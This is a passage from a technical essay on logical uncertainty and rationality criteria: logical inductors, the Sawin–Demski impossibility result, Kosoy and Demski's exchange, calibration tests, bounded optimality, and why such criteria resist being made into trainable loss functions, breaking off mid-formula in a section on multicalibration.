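It is hard to say in advance what would count as a good account of logical uncertainty, so researchers have usually listed the properties a good reasoner should have and looked for conflicts between them. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 such properties from the literature. They designed their algorithm, LIA, to have only two of them, and proved that ten more follow.

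| Property | What it requires | Logical inductors |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | A program can produce the probabilities and refine them | By design |
| Inexploitability | Nobody can run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice | By design |
| Coherence in the limit | The final probabilities obey the probability axioms | Derived |
| Approximate coherence | Probabilities respect logical relations before anyone proves them | Derived |
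| Statistical patterns | A far digit of π is a 7 with probability of about 10% | Derived |
| Calibration | About 30% of the claims given 30% are true | Derived |
| Non-dogmatism | No claim stays at 0 or 1 without a disproof or proof | Derived |
| Uniform non-dogmatism | A consistent theory that a program can list has positive probability as a whole | Derived |
| Universal inductivity | Given enough time, the beliefs dominate the universal semimeasure | Derived |
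| Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional probabilities roughly follow Bayes' rule | Derived |
| Introspection | The reasoner knows what it believes | Derived |
| Self-trust | The reasoner expects its later beliefs to be more accurate | Derived |
| Gaifman inductivity | Belief in a true universal claim approaches certainty as the examples approach all examples | Fail |
| Efficiency | The algorithm runs fast enough to use | Fail |
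| Decision rationality | The reasoner thinks about what matters for a decision, at the least cost | Fail |
| Counterpossible questions | "What if Fermat's last theorem were false?" gets a sensible answer | Unclear |
| Old evidence | A new theory gains credit for explaining facts already known | Unclear |

Many of these properties are easy to achieve one at a time. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a reasoner who gives every sentence a probability of 1 believes all theorems long before anyone proves them. One who gives each sentence 0 until someone proves it, and 1 afterwards, eventually believes exactly the provable sentences. A reasoner can even be coherent in the limit while being certain both that a program will output 0 and that it will output 1, as long as she corrects herself once the program has run. These tricks don't satisfy a condition that implies ten properties at once,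 which is some evidence that the condition captures part of good reasoning.

A critic who posted as IAFF User 240 accepted the theorems but thought they proved too little. The critic argued that a faster version of LIA with a well-chosen order of traders might work well, but the criterion would not explain why. A reply in the forum thread *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper* defends putting traders with short descriptions first, because simple patterns are more likely to be useful. It also predicts that logical induction will have efficient counterparts for some large, natural class of problems. That may be right, but the reply partly concedes the criticism, because the order of the traders comes from a belief about which patterns matter, and the criterion does not require any particular order.

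### Theorems that outlive the algorithm

Suppose a program always prints a single digit, but its run on input n cannot finish until long after day n. Let φ_n be the sentence "the output on input n is at most 9". The deductive process D eventually proves each φ_n. In any logical inductor, the price of φ_n on day n approaches 1 as n grows, because otherwise a trader could profit from the pattern.

The trader buys a share of φ_n on day n if the price is below 0.90, but never holds more than one share whose sentence is still unproved. It therefore never has more than 90 cents at risk, and each share eventually brings a profit of at least 10 cents. If the price were below 0.90 on infinitely many days, the trader could always buy again after each proof, and its profits would grow without limit. (Reducing the orders gradually between 0.90 and 0.95 makes the strategy continuous and still leaves a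 profit of 5 cents a share.) The same argument works for 0.99 or any other price below 1.

This argument does not use MarketMaker, Budgeter or TradingFirm. If someone invents a better algorithm and proves that it meets the criterion, this theorem and all the others apply to it immediately. Without the criterion, each new algorithm would need its own proofs of convergence, calibration and other properties.

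But a theorem about every logical inductor can guarantee only what holds for even the worst of them. Changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor, so the theorem about φ_n allows a price of 0 on each of the first million days. It is less clear how far two logical inductors may differ in the limit. *Universal Inductors*, a forum post, describes a related criterion under which prices form a probability distribution at every stage. The post leaves open whether the final beliefs of any two universal inductors dominate each other, as any two universal semimeasures do.

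### When a list of wishes is impossible

Gaifman inductivity is attractive because it seems that someone who checks more and more even numbers, and finds that each is the sum of two primes, should become ever more certain that all of them are. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved at a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that this property conflicts with others we want a reasoner to have. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), a computable reasoner with modestly coherent beliefs who comes to believe every true claim of this kind must give arbitrarily low probabilities to some true claims of a slightly more complex kind. These have the form "for every x there is a y", like the claim that above every number there is a pair of twin primes.

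A sentence that refers to its own probability shows how the conflict arises. Let P_m be the reasoner's probabilities on day m, and suppose they settle down over time. Because a program computes them, arithmetic can express the sentence

$$G:\quad\text{for every } k\ge 1 \text{ there is an } m>k \text{ with } P_m(G)<\frac{1}{k}.$$

Suppose the probability of G settles at a positive number, such as 0.2. From some day on, it is always above 0.1, so for some large k, P_m(G) is at least 1/k on every later day. This is a true universal claim, and anyone can check each case by running the program, so a Gaifman-inductive reasoner becomes certain of it. But the claim contradicts G, so coherence requires the probability of G to go to 0, not 0.2.

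The probability of G must therefore go to 0, so for every k it eventually falls below 1/k. G is the claim that this happens, so G is true. The reasoner ends up certain that G is false, although G is true and nobody can disprove it. This violates non-dogmatism.

Garrabrant and colleagues kept computability, coherence and non-dogmatism and gave up Gaifman inductivity. As a result, a logical inductor never becomes certain of some true universal claims. For instance, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so a logical inductor that learns from proofs in Peano arithmetic will keep its probability that no contradiction exists below 1, however many proofs it checks without finding one. The impossibility result also rules out a 2013 proposal by Hutter and colleagues as a basis for any algorithm, because no program can approximate the probabilities it defines.

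Such a result ends one search, but finding out which assumption to give up can take more work. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, study a framework that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982. It has three conditions:

1. Every truth of arithmetic has probability 1.
2. Probabilities add for statements that exclude each other.
3. The probability that some number has a property is the limit of the probabilities that one of the first n numbers has it.

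No formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no program can compute them. The arithmetical sentences with probability 1 would be exactly the true ones, so a formula that defined the probabilities would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible.

Mercier and colleagues find that dropping the third condition does not solve the problem, because that condition already follows from an assumption behind the other two, which is that every possible world contains the ordinary whole numbers and nothing else. They therefore restate the first two conditions in terms of what can be proved. The resulting probabilities can be defined in arithmetic but are still not computable.

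An impossibility proof can also fail to cover a case nobody had considered. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* is about reasoners who update by Bayes' rule whenever they see a proof. Suppose A and B are unrelated and each has a probability of 1/2. A proof that A implies B rules out the case where A is true and B is false, which lowers the probability of A to 1/3. Proofs that A implies two more unrelated sentences lower it to 1/5 and then 1/9. Proofs that other sentences imply A raise it again, so someone who chooses which theorems to present can move the probability up and down forever without presenting anything false.

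That argument assumed that the reasoner conditions only on the sentence proved. *An Untrollable Mathematician* reports that Sam Eisenstat found a simple prior and a way of updating it that uses further information, and that nobody can manipulate the resulting probabilities like this. These probabilities also converge to a coherent distribution. The earlier proof was still useful because it identified the assumption that Eisenstat had to change.

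Some philosophers use impossibility to choose between norms. If probabilities need to add only over finite collections, a reasoner may give every whole number a probability of 0 of winning a lottery and still be certain that one of them will win. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* argues against such beliefs on the ground that, for a broad class of problems, no program can compute them, so a bounded reasoner cannot have them. This argument depends on the principle that a norm must be achievable. Anyone who treats norms as ideals, as Leike and Hutter do in settling for limit computability, can reject it.

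### Weakening a criterion

People can also revise a criterion and work out exactly what the revision changes. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) describes an early example of this for logical uncertainty. No computable reasoner can be fully coherent at a finite time, so in 2012 Demski proposed that on day n a reasoner should at least be certain of every theorem with a proof of length n or less. The 2016 paper was an attempt to find a stronger condition that a program could still meet, and the logical induction criterion is stronger still.

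*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* proves that a market fails the criterion if it uses the limit of a logical inductor's beliefs as its prices every day. Some people find this consequence of the criterion itself troubling, because one might expect those limiting beliefs to be the best of all.

Suppose D never settles any sentence in an endless list of unrelated sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. At fixed, coherent prices, either φ₁ or its negation costs at most 50 cents. Joining the cheaper one by "and" to φ₂ or to its negation gives two possible sentences, at least one of which costs at most 25 cents, and each further step halves this limit. A trader who knows which sentence is cheaper can buy one share of it at each step for no more than $1 in total. Some plausible world makes all the purchased sentences true, so the possible gain has no limit, as with the earlier trader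 that kept buying a sentence as its price fell towards zero.

A forum commenter reported a weaker criterion, "weak logical induction", that accepts constant prices. The commenter recalled that any procedure that meets this criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one, and credited Eisenstat with most of the work on the proof. The weaker criterion would then add only markets tailored to one deductive process, which do well because their design uses advance knowledge of what that process will prove. If this is right, the strange result about constant prices matters little, because a reasoner who has to learn cannot take advantage of the weaker rule. But the commenter was working from memory, allowed that the theorem might need further assumptions, and later confirmed that the proof was still unpublished.

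Comparing criteria like this requires exact definitions, but the definitions don't show which criterion to choose. The commenter preferred to accept more procedures as rational unless excluding them brought some benefit. Someone who thinks rational beliefs should eventually stop changing has a different reason to weaken the rule.

### The exchange between Kosoy and Demski

In 2019, Kosoy and Demski discussed online whether an advanced agent would use logic. Demski thought it probably would. An agent cares about reward, but it can learn a great deal from predicting what it will see, even before it acts. He argued that it could similarly learn from reasoning about situations before it observes them, for example by making up mathematical puzzles to improve its skills.

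Kosoy replied that he was thinking about what happens inside the algorithm, while she was thinking about which conditions it satisfies. She trusted her approach more because people can only speculate about how intelligent agents work but should be able to explain what an intelligent agent is. She thought puzzles might be useful, but she wanted a precise statement of the advantage they are supposed to bring.

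Her own example was prediction. A regret bound for an acting learner refers only to reward, but the algorithms she used to prove such bounds rely on models of the world. They draw an environment from the learner's current beliefs and act as if it were the real one. The criterion thus gives a reason for modelling, which might otherwise look like an arbitrary habit. That reason is limited, because the proof shows only that modelling is one way to achieve the bound, and another algorithm might achieve it without models.

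Demski answered that he cared about criteria too, but was less sure which one was right. He thought Kosoy had a fairly fixed notion of regret and was looking for algorithms that achieve it, while he was looking for a notion of regret that captured something he wanted to understand. Kosoy disagreed, and said that refining the notion of regret was an important part of her work as well.

Demski saw logical induction as a success of this kind. People can estimate how likely an unproved conjecture is to be true, and the criterion gave him an account of what it means to do this well. He granted that the model is infeasible, so people must be using some other method, which remains unexplained. Kosoy doubted that formal logic was the important part, but she said that logical induction had influenced her move from strict Bayesianism towards incomplete models.

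The most useful result of the exchange was Kosoy's sketch of a criterion that might capture Demski's idea. Suppose part of the world behaves like a short program that takes a day to run, and a much longer program gives the same answers in a second. An agent could learn the short program from fairly few observations, but the program's predictions would arrive too late to use. Learning the long program from observation alone would take far more data. An agent connected to a computer could instead discover in its free time that the two programs agree, and then use the fast one.

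Kosoy turned this into a rough requirement. The agent should be able to exploit a mathematical hypothesis combined with a physical one after doing enough calculations for the complexity of the mathematical hypothesis and making enough observations for the complexity of the physical one. She called the underlying idea half-baked and had not worked out the details. Still, the requirement describes what reasoning in advance should achieve, so someone could now try to prove that an algorithm achieves it or that none can. Kosoy's insistence on a precise condition helped, and so did Demski's intuition about what happens inside an agent, which suggested what condition to look for.

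People disagree about how much credit the method deserves for logical induction. Garrabrant and colleagues call Dutch book arguments a key inspiration for their criterion. In a later forum discussion, someone writing as the inventor of logical inductors doubted that thinking about Dutch books had led to the invention and suggested that formal justification does not create theories, but did not hold this view very firmly. A criterion can still be valuable if it comes after the algorithm. Another participant in the discussion compared the case to a machine learning method whose theory was developed to explain why it worked and then led to new algorithms.

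### Passing without knowing anything

Suppose it rains every other day, and a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day. She is perfectly calibrated, but she has missed the pattern.

More troublingly, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in the 1990s that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. She has to randomise her forecasts, as does a forecaster who must answer yes or no, because an opponent could otherwise prove either of them wrong every day.

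In one method, the forecaster uses only the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and records how often it rained after each. If some value has matched the record well so far, she uses it. Otherwise, there must be two neighbouring values where it rained too often after the lower one and too seldom after the higher one, because it cannot rain too seldom after a forecast of 0 or too often after a forecast of 1. She then chooses between the two at random, with odds that make the errors tend to cancel. Her calibration error shrinks to about the distance between neighbouring values, so a finer scale makes it smaller. Like MarketMaker, the method relies on a point between too low and too high, and she doesn't need to know the outcomes in advance.

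Alvaro Sandroni extended the problem to a much wider range of tests in 2003. Suppose a test compares forecasts with outcomes over a fixed number of days, and anyone who forecasts the true probabilities passes at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. In the corresponding game, Nature chooses the weather and the forecaster wins if she passes. If she knew the probabilities Nature was using, she could win at least 95% of the time by forecasting them. The minimax theorem for such games implies that she can do as well without that knowledge by choosing her forecasts at random in the right way, so a single random method passes the test with a probability of at least 95% on every sequence.

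This objection is serious for tests that use only a forecaster's own record, but weaker against a criterion that compares her with rivals. When it rains every other day, a constant forecast of 50% loses 0.69 a day under log loss, or 69 over 100 days, while an expert who knows the pattern loses nothing. If the comparison class contains that expert and fifteen others, the bound for an equal mixture allows a total regret of only 2.77, so the forecaster must soon predict the pattern to meet it. Likewise, a trader who knew the pattern would exploit a market where a bet on rain always cost 50 cents.

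LIA also starts out knowing nothing and is certain to meet its criterion, so meeting it shows that a reasoner learns any pattern that some member of the class can profit from, not that she knew anything to begin with. As with regret, the strength of the criterion therefore depends heavily on the choice of class.

### Momentum and fitness

There might also be no precise theory of rationality to find. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on this debate, credits Richard Ngo with introducing the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018. Ngo used it for the view that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum can be defined with a short equation. Fitness is essential to biology, but no biologist can write a simple equation for it in terms of an organism's basic traits, because it depends on the whole organism and its environment.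 Ngo noted that human and animal intelligence and neural networks are all messy, and suspected that intelligence resembles fitness in this respect.

Kosoy replied that Occam's razor gives a reason to expect a simple theory of reasoning. Ngo found this unconvincing and pointed out that mathematics can be used to analyse noughts and crosses but is far more complicated than the game. Another reply accepted the comparison with fitness but denied that it was a strong objection. Biologists learn a lot from general theories of evolution, although applying them to a real species also takes a great deal of observation.

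The second reply is better, because it does not depend on intelligence being simple. The theorems about regret, dominance and exploitation are true whether or not real minds are messy, just as theorems about populations are true of any population that satisfies their assumptions. But this reply shifts the dispute to how much people can learn about real systems from the theorems. By 2020, Ngo himself thought the core disagreement was about how much people can learn about the AI systems that worry them from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence. A critic of MIRI's research listed three claims that the research depends on: that there is more to learn about ideal agents, that learning it would help people build AI systems they understand better, and that this would happen in time to make a difference. No theorem about a criterion can establish the last two. According to the wiki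 page, the participants also disagree about what the dispute is.

### The cost of thinking

The logical induction criterion limits the traders to polynomial time but sets no limit on the reasoner. LIA refines its probabilities for every sentence in turn, whether or not anyone needs them. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that it therefore fails the requirements of efficiency and decision rationality. This is the same problem Simon raised, that an ideal is of little use to someone who has to act before she could work it out.

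Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian responded to this problem in 1995 with a different criterion, *bounded optimality*. They judge programs instead of individual actions. Let V(ℓ, M, E) be the expected utility of running program ℓ on machine M in the environments E. The bounded-optimal program is

$$\ell^*=\arg\max_{\ell}\;V(\ell,M,E),$$

where ℓ ranges over all the programs that M can run. Thinking has a cost here because the world does not wait. Suppose a quick program takes one second to find an answer worth 80 points, a careful one takes 30 seconds to find an answer worth 95, and each second of delay costs a point. The quick program earns 79 and the careful one 65. On a machine ten times as fast, they earn 79.9 and 92, so the careful program becomes the better one. A program that first considers how long to think has to pay for that time as well.

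Bounded optimality is still a criterion, since it does not describe how the best program works or how to find it. It therefore answers the objection that criteria must ignore the cost of thinking. But finding the best program for a given machine can be extremely hard, and small changes to the machine may change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore also proposed a weaker version. A program ℓ is *asymptotically* bounded optimal if there is a constant k such that, on all sufficiently complex problems, running it on a machine k times as fast does at least as well as the best program on the original machine:

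$$V(\ell,kM,E_n)\;\ge\;\max_{\ell'}V(\ell',M,E_n)\quad\text{for all large } n,$$

where E_n contains the problems of complexity n. This is easier to prove, and the result no longer depends on minor details of the hardware. But k may be large, and someone who has only the original machine gets no guarantee from it. Both versions also need a description of the environments and how likely each one is, so they work best for a well-defined task such as sorting mail.

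## Why a criterion over all traders, environments or programs gives no usable loss function

A system's builders could try to turn a criterion into a usable loss function, one that is computable and graded, and that decreases as the system gets closer to meeting the criterion. There are several candidates for each of regret bounds, Solomonoff optimality and the logical induction criterion. They all fail, but for different reasons, some of which don't apply to all three criteria.

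### A finite record fits both a pass and a failure

The simplest candidate loss function is 0 for a system that meets the criterion and 1 for any other. Suppose a trader has gained $500 against a market by day 1,000 and never risked more than $5. It exploits the market if its gains grow without bound, but not if they stop at $501. The logical induction criterion requires such a trader's gains to be bounded but does not specify the bound, so whether the market meets the criterion cannot be determined from the accounts on any given day.

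Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. The proof turns a trader that exploits the first market into one that exploits the second. The new trader uses the old trader's formulas with the first market's early prices written in as fixed numbers, because the formulas may refer to prices that are different in the second market. For example, a trader might buy as many shares each day as the price of φ on day 1. If that price was 0.50 in the first market and is 0 in the second, an unmodified copy would never buy anything. The new trader buys and sells the same numbers of shares as the old one and pays different prices on only finitely many days, so their values never differ by more than a fixed amount. If one has unlimited gains and limited losses, the other does too.

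Both markets must be computable, and the new trader's program must be able to store the old prices, which it can if only finitely many sentences have a price above 0 on each day that differs, as in LIA. The theorem as stated omits this finiteness condition, but it can fail without it. Let χ_n be the sentence "the price of χ_n on day n is below 0.5", which a logical inductor prices close to 0.50 on day n when n is large. Suppose someone replaces the inductor's day 1 prices with a list that prices every true χ_n at 1 and every false one at 0. A program can compute this list because it can compute the market's later prices. A trader can then look up whether each χ_n is true and gain about 50 cents from every bet, so changing a single day's prices has made the market exploitable.

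Suppose market A uses the prices of the logical induction algorithm (LIA) for a million days and prices everything at 0 from then on, while market B prices everything at 0 for a million days and then uses LIA's prices. Only market B is a logical inductor. But any loss computed from the first million days gives A the same score as LIA, and B the same score as a market that always prices everything at 0. A longer record does not help, because the markets could switch after a billion days instead.

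Vanishing regret per round has the same weakness, since later rounds can dilute any early loss. Dominance also survives changes to finitely many of a predictor's forecasts, as long as every new forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, because the changes only alter the constants. But a forecast of exactly 0 violates dominance immediately, since some computable predictor gives a positive probability to every finite sequence.

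Bounds with stated constants are much easier to test. With sixteen experts and 1,000 rounds, exponential weights guarantees a regret of at most 37. If a forecaster has lost 500 points and one expert has lost 450, that comparison alone shows that the forecaster fails the bound. Solomonoff's bound also has a stated constant, the length of the rival's program. A forecaster that loses 140 bits on data that a 100-bit program predicts perfectly fails this bound. Confirming that a forecaster meets a bound is harder, because it requires checking every rival over every round. That is easy for sixteen experts over 1,000 rounds but impossible for all programs over all future rounds.

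### No program can compute how long to wait

Builders could ignore the early days and score the system only after a waiting period. Regret bounds for a finite list of experts make this possible, because builders can calculate when the bound per round falls below a chosen level.

Logical inductors do not allow it. Suppose f(φ, ε) is a waiting period that works for every theorem φ of some theory, such as Peano arithmetic, and every positive margin ε:

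$$\text{if } \varphi \text{ is a theorem, then } P_n(\varphi) > 1-\varepsilon \text{ for all } n > f(\varphi,\varepsilon).$$

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute such an f. If one could, a low price after the deadline would show that a sentence has no proof. For example, suppose f gave day 1,000,000 as the deadline after which the sentence's price must be above 0.90 if the sentence is a theorem. A price of 0.72 on the next day would then show that it is not a theorem.

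To turn this into a test for any sentence φ, run two searches side by side:

1. Look for a proof of φ. If one turns up, answer "theorem".
2. Look for a whole number b and a day n later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is at most 1 − 1/b. If such a pair turns up, answer "not a theorem".

If φ is a theorem, the first search eventually finds a proof, and the second never finds anything because every deadline holds. If φ is not a theorem, the first search never succeeds. Non-dogmatism then ensures the price of φ settles below 1, so for some large enough b it eventually stays below 1 − 1/b, and the second search succeeds. The test would therefore always correctly decide whether φ is a theorem. No program can do this for a theory that can describe computer programs, so no program can compute f.

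The final gap between the price and 1 can also be extremely small. Garrabrant and colleagues guarantee that the limiting price of an unprovable sentence is at most

$$1 - C\,2^{-\kappa(\varphi)},$$

where C is a fixed positive constant and κ(φ) is the length of the shortest program that prints φ. For a sentence with a 40-bit program, the guaranteed gap is less than C divided by a trillion. A price of 0.999999 therefore reveals little about whether the sentence has a proof.

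Using the limiting prices as training targets does not avoid the problem. A sentence's limiting price is 1 exactly when the sentence is a theorem, so a program that could calculate these prices to any desired accuracy could again decide what is provable. The result does not rule out a waiting period for a limited set of sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between the time an inductor takes to compute each day's prices and the number of days its prices take to settle, but they have not worked it out. Even LIA's running time depends on the order in which it lists traders and rational numbers.

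### The worst case over the whole class

Another candidate is the largest gain that any trader in the class has made so far while risking at most $1. This is misleading over a finite number of days, because the limit on the traders' computing time has no effect. A polynomial-time program may contain a table of any finite length, so for every n, some trader's program contains the right answers for the first n days.

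Suppose a market prices each possible value of a distant digit of π at 10 cents, and the deductive process settles one such digit a day. A trader whose table happens to contain the right digits bets all its money each day and multiplies it by ten. It turns $1 into $1 million in six days, although the market has made no mistake. The trader stops gaining when its table runs out, so it does not exploit the market. But other traders have longer tables, so the largest gain by any trader grows without limit, even against LIA. The criterion avoids this problem by allowing a different limit on each trader's gains.

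Builders usually know a system's program as well as its record, so they might try to check the criterion from the code. Let low_k(n) and high_k(n) be the lowest and highest plausible values of trader k's holdings on day n. A program can compute both, because it can list the efficient traders, and only finitely many combinations of true and false affect a trader's value on a given day. A market then meets the criterion exactly if

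$$\forall k\,\forall b\;\;\exists n\,\exists B\;\;\forall m:\quad \text{low}_k(n) < -b \;\text{ or }\; \text{high}_k(m)\le B.$$

For each trader k and each amount b, the criterion requires either a day on which the trader was down by more than b in some plausible world, or a limit B that its value never exceeds. This condition has three alternating blocks of quantifiers ("for every", "there is", "for every"), so logicians call it Π₃. Garrabrant and colleagues do not give this count, but it follows from their definitions. The count is only an upper limit, because another formulation might need fewer blocks.

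Conditions like this belong to the *arithmetical hierarchy*, which classifies problems by how far they are beyond ordinary computation. Leike and Hutter explain its levels with imaginary machines that can query an oracle about whether a machine from the level below ever halts.

Whether a market meets the logical induction criterion is not limit computable. For example, a market could use LIA's prices but set the price of "1+1=2" to $0.50 on every day n for which n and n + 2 are both prime. If there are only finitely many such pairs, this market differs from LIA on finitely many days and is a logical inductor. If there are infinitely many, a trader can exploit the market by waiting for a proof of "1+1=2" and then buying that sentence whenever its price is below $0.75. Determining from the code whether this market meets the criterion would therefore settle the twin prime conjecture.

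The same construction works if the price falls to $0.50 each time some other program prints a new line. Checking the criterion then means deciding whether that program prints infinitely many lines. Even a procedure that may change its answer a finite number of times cannot always get this right.

Solomonoff optimality is easy to check for any program anyone could train. By the diagonal argument, no computable predictor dominates the whole class, so all such programs fail. A loss of 0 for passing and 1 for failing would be 1 for all of them, so it could not be used to choose between them.

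### Weighting the class into one sum

Adding up the weighted results of all members of the class avoids taking a maximum. TradingFirm already does this for traders, and any market that keeps TradingFirm's value below a fixed limit is a logical inductor. TradingFirm's highest plausible value on day n is a single number that a program can compute, although doing so takes a great deal of computation.

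Most traders barely affect this number. The copy of trader k with budget b has so little weight that the proof for LIA only limits its gains to 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For trader 10 with a budget of $5, the limit is 3 × 2¹⁵, or $98,304. For trader 20 with the same budget, it is about $101 million. These limits follow from the lemmas of Garrabrant and colleagues, and nobody has shown that a trader ever gains that much against LIA. Copies with larger budgets make the same trades, and including them halves the limits, but trader 10's limit is still about $49,000.

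How long a market could keep making the same mistake depends on how the trader bets. If trader 10 stakes its whole $5 and doubles its money every time, it passes $98,304 on its fifteenth bet. To gain that much by buying one share a day at 50 cents, it needs 196,608 days, about 538 years, even if it is always right. The sum therefore responds quickly to a pattern only if a trader that reinvests its profits, or starts with large orders, comes early on the list.

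The limit does bound how often a price can swing. Suppose the trader that profits when LIA's price for a sentence swings between 0.40 and 0.60 is number 10 and makes no trades before day 10. It never loses more than 50 cents, so a budget of $1 is enough, and its gains stay below $6,144. Each full swing earns it at least 10 cents, so the price can make at most about 61,000 full swings. Like the bound on errors in Solomonoff's theory, this limits the number of mistakes but not when the last one occurs.

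Choosing other weights would not remove the problem, because the weights of infinitely many traders must approach zero if their sum is finite. Builders can give any particular trader a large weight, but they cannot do so for all of them. Small weights matter much less in prediction. A predictor with a weight of 1/32,768 can beat the Bayesian mixture by at most 15 bits, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the weight.

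The sum can also be lower at a worse price. Suppose φ is false, trader 1 always buys one share, and trader 2 always sells one. At a price of 90 cents, trader 1 loses 90 cents once the deductive process refutes φ, and trader 2 gains 90 cents. The copies of trader 1 have a total weight of 1/2 and those of trader 2 have 1/4, so the sum falls by 22.5 cents. At the much better price of 1 cent, it falls by only 0.25 cents. A system trained to lower the sum would learn to overprice φ until the budgets of trader 1 ran out. Counting only gains would remove this incentive, but the total could then grow without limit, because the proof for LIA limits each copy's weighted gain to $3 and there are infinitely many copies.

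### Rewards that nobody observed

A learner that acts cannot calculate its regret from its own record, because it never sees the rewards of the actions it did not take. Choosing actions at random partly solves this problem. If a gambler tosses a coin to choose between two slot machines, she can estimate what always playing the left one would have earned by doubling the rewards she received from it. The method becomes impractical for a long series of actions. If a policy is a fixed sequence of 20 left or right moves, a learner that moves at random follows it in only one run out of 1,048,576 on average. The method also requires the learner to start each run from the same place.

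Even someone who knew all the missing rewards would have to combine results from many environments. In the trap example, where the learner goes left or right and cannot turn back, a coin toss minimised worst-case regret. A larger class of environments can make the worst case useless for ranking policies. Suppose the class contains one environment for each of the 1,048,576 possible series of 20 left or right moves. Each environment has a door that opens only after the learner completes that environment's series. A wrong move locks the door forever, and the learner gets no other information. If the door opens, the learner receives a reward of 1 in every later round.

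A deterministic policy opens exactly one of these doors, so its worst-case reward is 0. A policy that tosses a coin for each move opens any given door with probability about one in a million, and no policy has a better worst case. The same problem affects any larger class that includes these environments, such as the class of all computable environments. A learner that did very well everywhere else would still score almost the same in the worst case as one that does nothing.

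Averaging over the environments still requires choosing weights. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that a policy with the highest weighted reward is Pareto optimal, because any policy that did at least as well in every environment and better in one would have a higher weighted reward. But every policy is Pareto optimal over all computable environments, so a loss based on Pareto optimality would be 0 for every policy.

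The weighted reward ranks policies, but the ranking can be almost anything, depending on the weights. Leike and Hutter prove that if an agent has a finite lifetime, then for any policy there is a universal mixture under which only that policy's actions are optimal. For example, some weights make pressing the same button every round the only optimal policy for an agent that lives for 1,000 rounds. If the agent's lifetime is unlimited, then for any computable policy there are weights under which an optimal agent's discounted reward in every environment is within 0.01 of that policy's. Requiring positive weights does not prevent this, because these mixtures already give every environment a positive weight.

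### Where each criterion breaks

In the table, a *universal element* is a single predictor, trader or policy that can stand in for the whole class, as TradingFirm does for traders.

| Criterion | Comparison class | Does a violation show in finite time? | Is there a universal element? | What breaks as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret bound with a stated constant, for prediction | A finite list of experts | Yes, one expert is enough | Yes, a weighted mixture | Very little, since regret is easy to compute |
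| Vanishing regret per round, for prediction | A finite list of experts | No | Yes, a weighted mixture | A finite record cannot separate a pass from a failure |
| Solomonoff optimality, with unstated constants | All lower semicomputable semimeasures | Only if a forecast is exactly 0 | Yes, the universal semimeasure, but no program can compute it | Every trainable system fails |
| Logical induction criterion | All efficiently computable traders | No | Yes, TradingFirm, which is computable but very slow | No program can compute a general waiting period, and a weighted sum hardly responds to most traders |
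| Sublinear regret, for a learner that acts | All computable environments | No | No, because of traps | Rewards are missing, and the worst case barely ranks policies |

### The case of log loss

The best argument against this view is that Solomonoff's theory already contains a usable loss function. His bound, which covers every program, uses log loss, and developers train language models by lowering their log loss on the next word or part of a word. They can compute this loss from finite text, it responds to small changes in the probabilities, and it falls as the predictions improve.

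Let L_P(x) be a model's total log loss on a text x, in bits, and let L_ν(x) be that of a rival predictor ν with a shortest program K(ν) bits long. The bound allows the model to lose K(ν) bits more than ν. The largest amount by which the model exceeds this allowance is

$$\max_\nu\bigl[L_P(x)-L_\nu(x)-K(\nu)\bigr] \;=\; L_P(x)-\min_\nu\bigl[L_\nu(x)+K(\nu)\bigr].$$

The last term depends on the text but not on the model, so any adjustment that lowers the model's log loss by 100 bits also lowers its regret to every program on that text by 100 bits. Nobody has to identify the best program or assign weights to the rivals. This exception to the difficulties above explains why a loss can be useful even though the criterion built on it covers an infinite class.

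For the same reason, the words "for every program" add nothing to the training signal. The last term would measure the remaining room for improvement, but no program can compute it. Suppose a model gives each of the first million digits of π a probability of 10%. Its log loss is about 3.32 million bits, exactly the same as on truly random digits. A program of a few thousand bits can print all of them, so the model's regret is more than 3.3 million bits. This regret cannot be inferred from the log loss alone, and small adjustments to the model are unlikely to produce a method for calculating π.

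Solomonoff's criterion also includes a guarantee about all other sequences and all later data. Log loss measures performance only on the data in hand. A model that has memorised a million symbols and guesses all later ones at random has zero log loss on the first million. Testing it on new text would reveal the guessing, but passing such a test would not show that a model dominates every program.

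Builders can therefore train on the performance measure inside a criterion, such as log loss, even though they cannot train on the full guarantee. Reward serves a similar purpose for a learner that acts. In a fixed environment, the best policy's reward does not depend on what the learner does, so a change that raises the learner's expected reward lowers its regret by the same amount. But the learner has to try a change to find out whether it helps, so this method works best in simulators, where the learner can start again after a disaster.

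The exception is narrower for logical induction, because a trader's profit depends on the market's own prices. Builders can compute the log loss of a market's prices on sentences the deductive process has settled. If the process never settles φ, neither φ nor its negation has a known truth value to score against. Pricing both at $0.40 every day then adds nothing to the log loss, although a trader can exploit those prices.

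## Narrowing the criterion until it can be measured or trained on

A criterion that covers every trader, program or environment is a poor training target, but builders can often train on a narrower one. They can restrict the tests to a list, draw programs at random, or compare a method with a single rival. Each option loses part of the original guarantee.

### Calibration for many groups at once

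Suppose a lender predicts that every applicant has a 70% chance of repaying a loan, and 70% do repay. The predictions are calibrated, but half of the applicants live in the city, where 90% repay, and half live in the country, where 50% do.

*Multicalibration* requires predictions to be calibrated within every group on a list. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proposes it as a protection against discrimination in predictions about matters such as loans and cancer diagnoses. In a simplified version, every prediction is a multiple of some tolerance α. For a group S on the list C and a prediction v, let ȳ(S, v) be the share of people in S with prediction v for whom the event happens. The condition is

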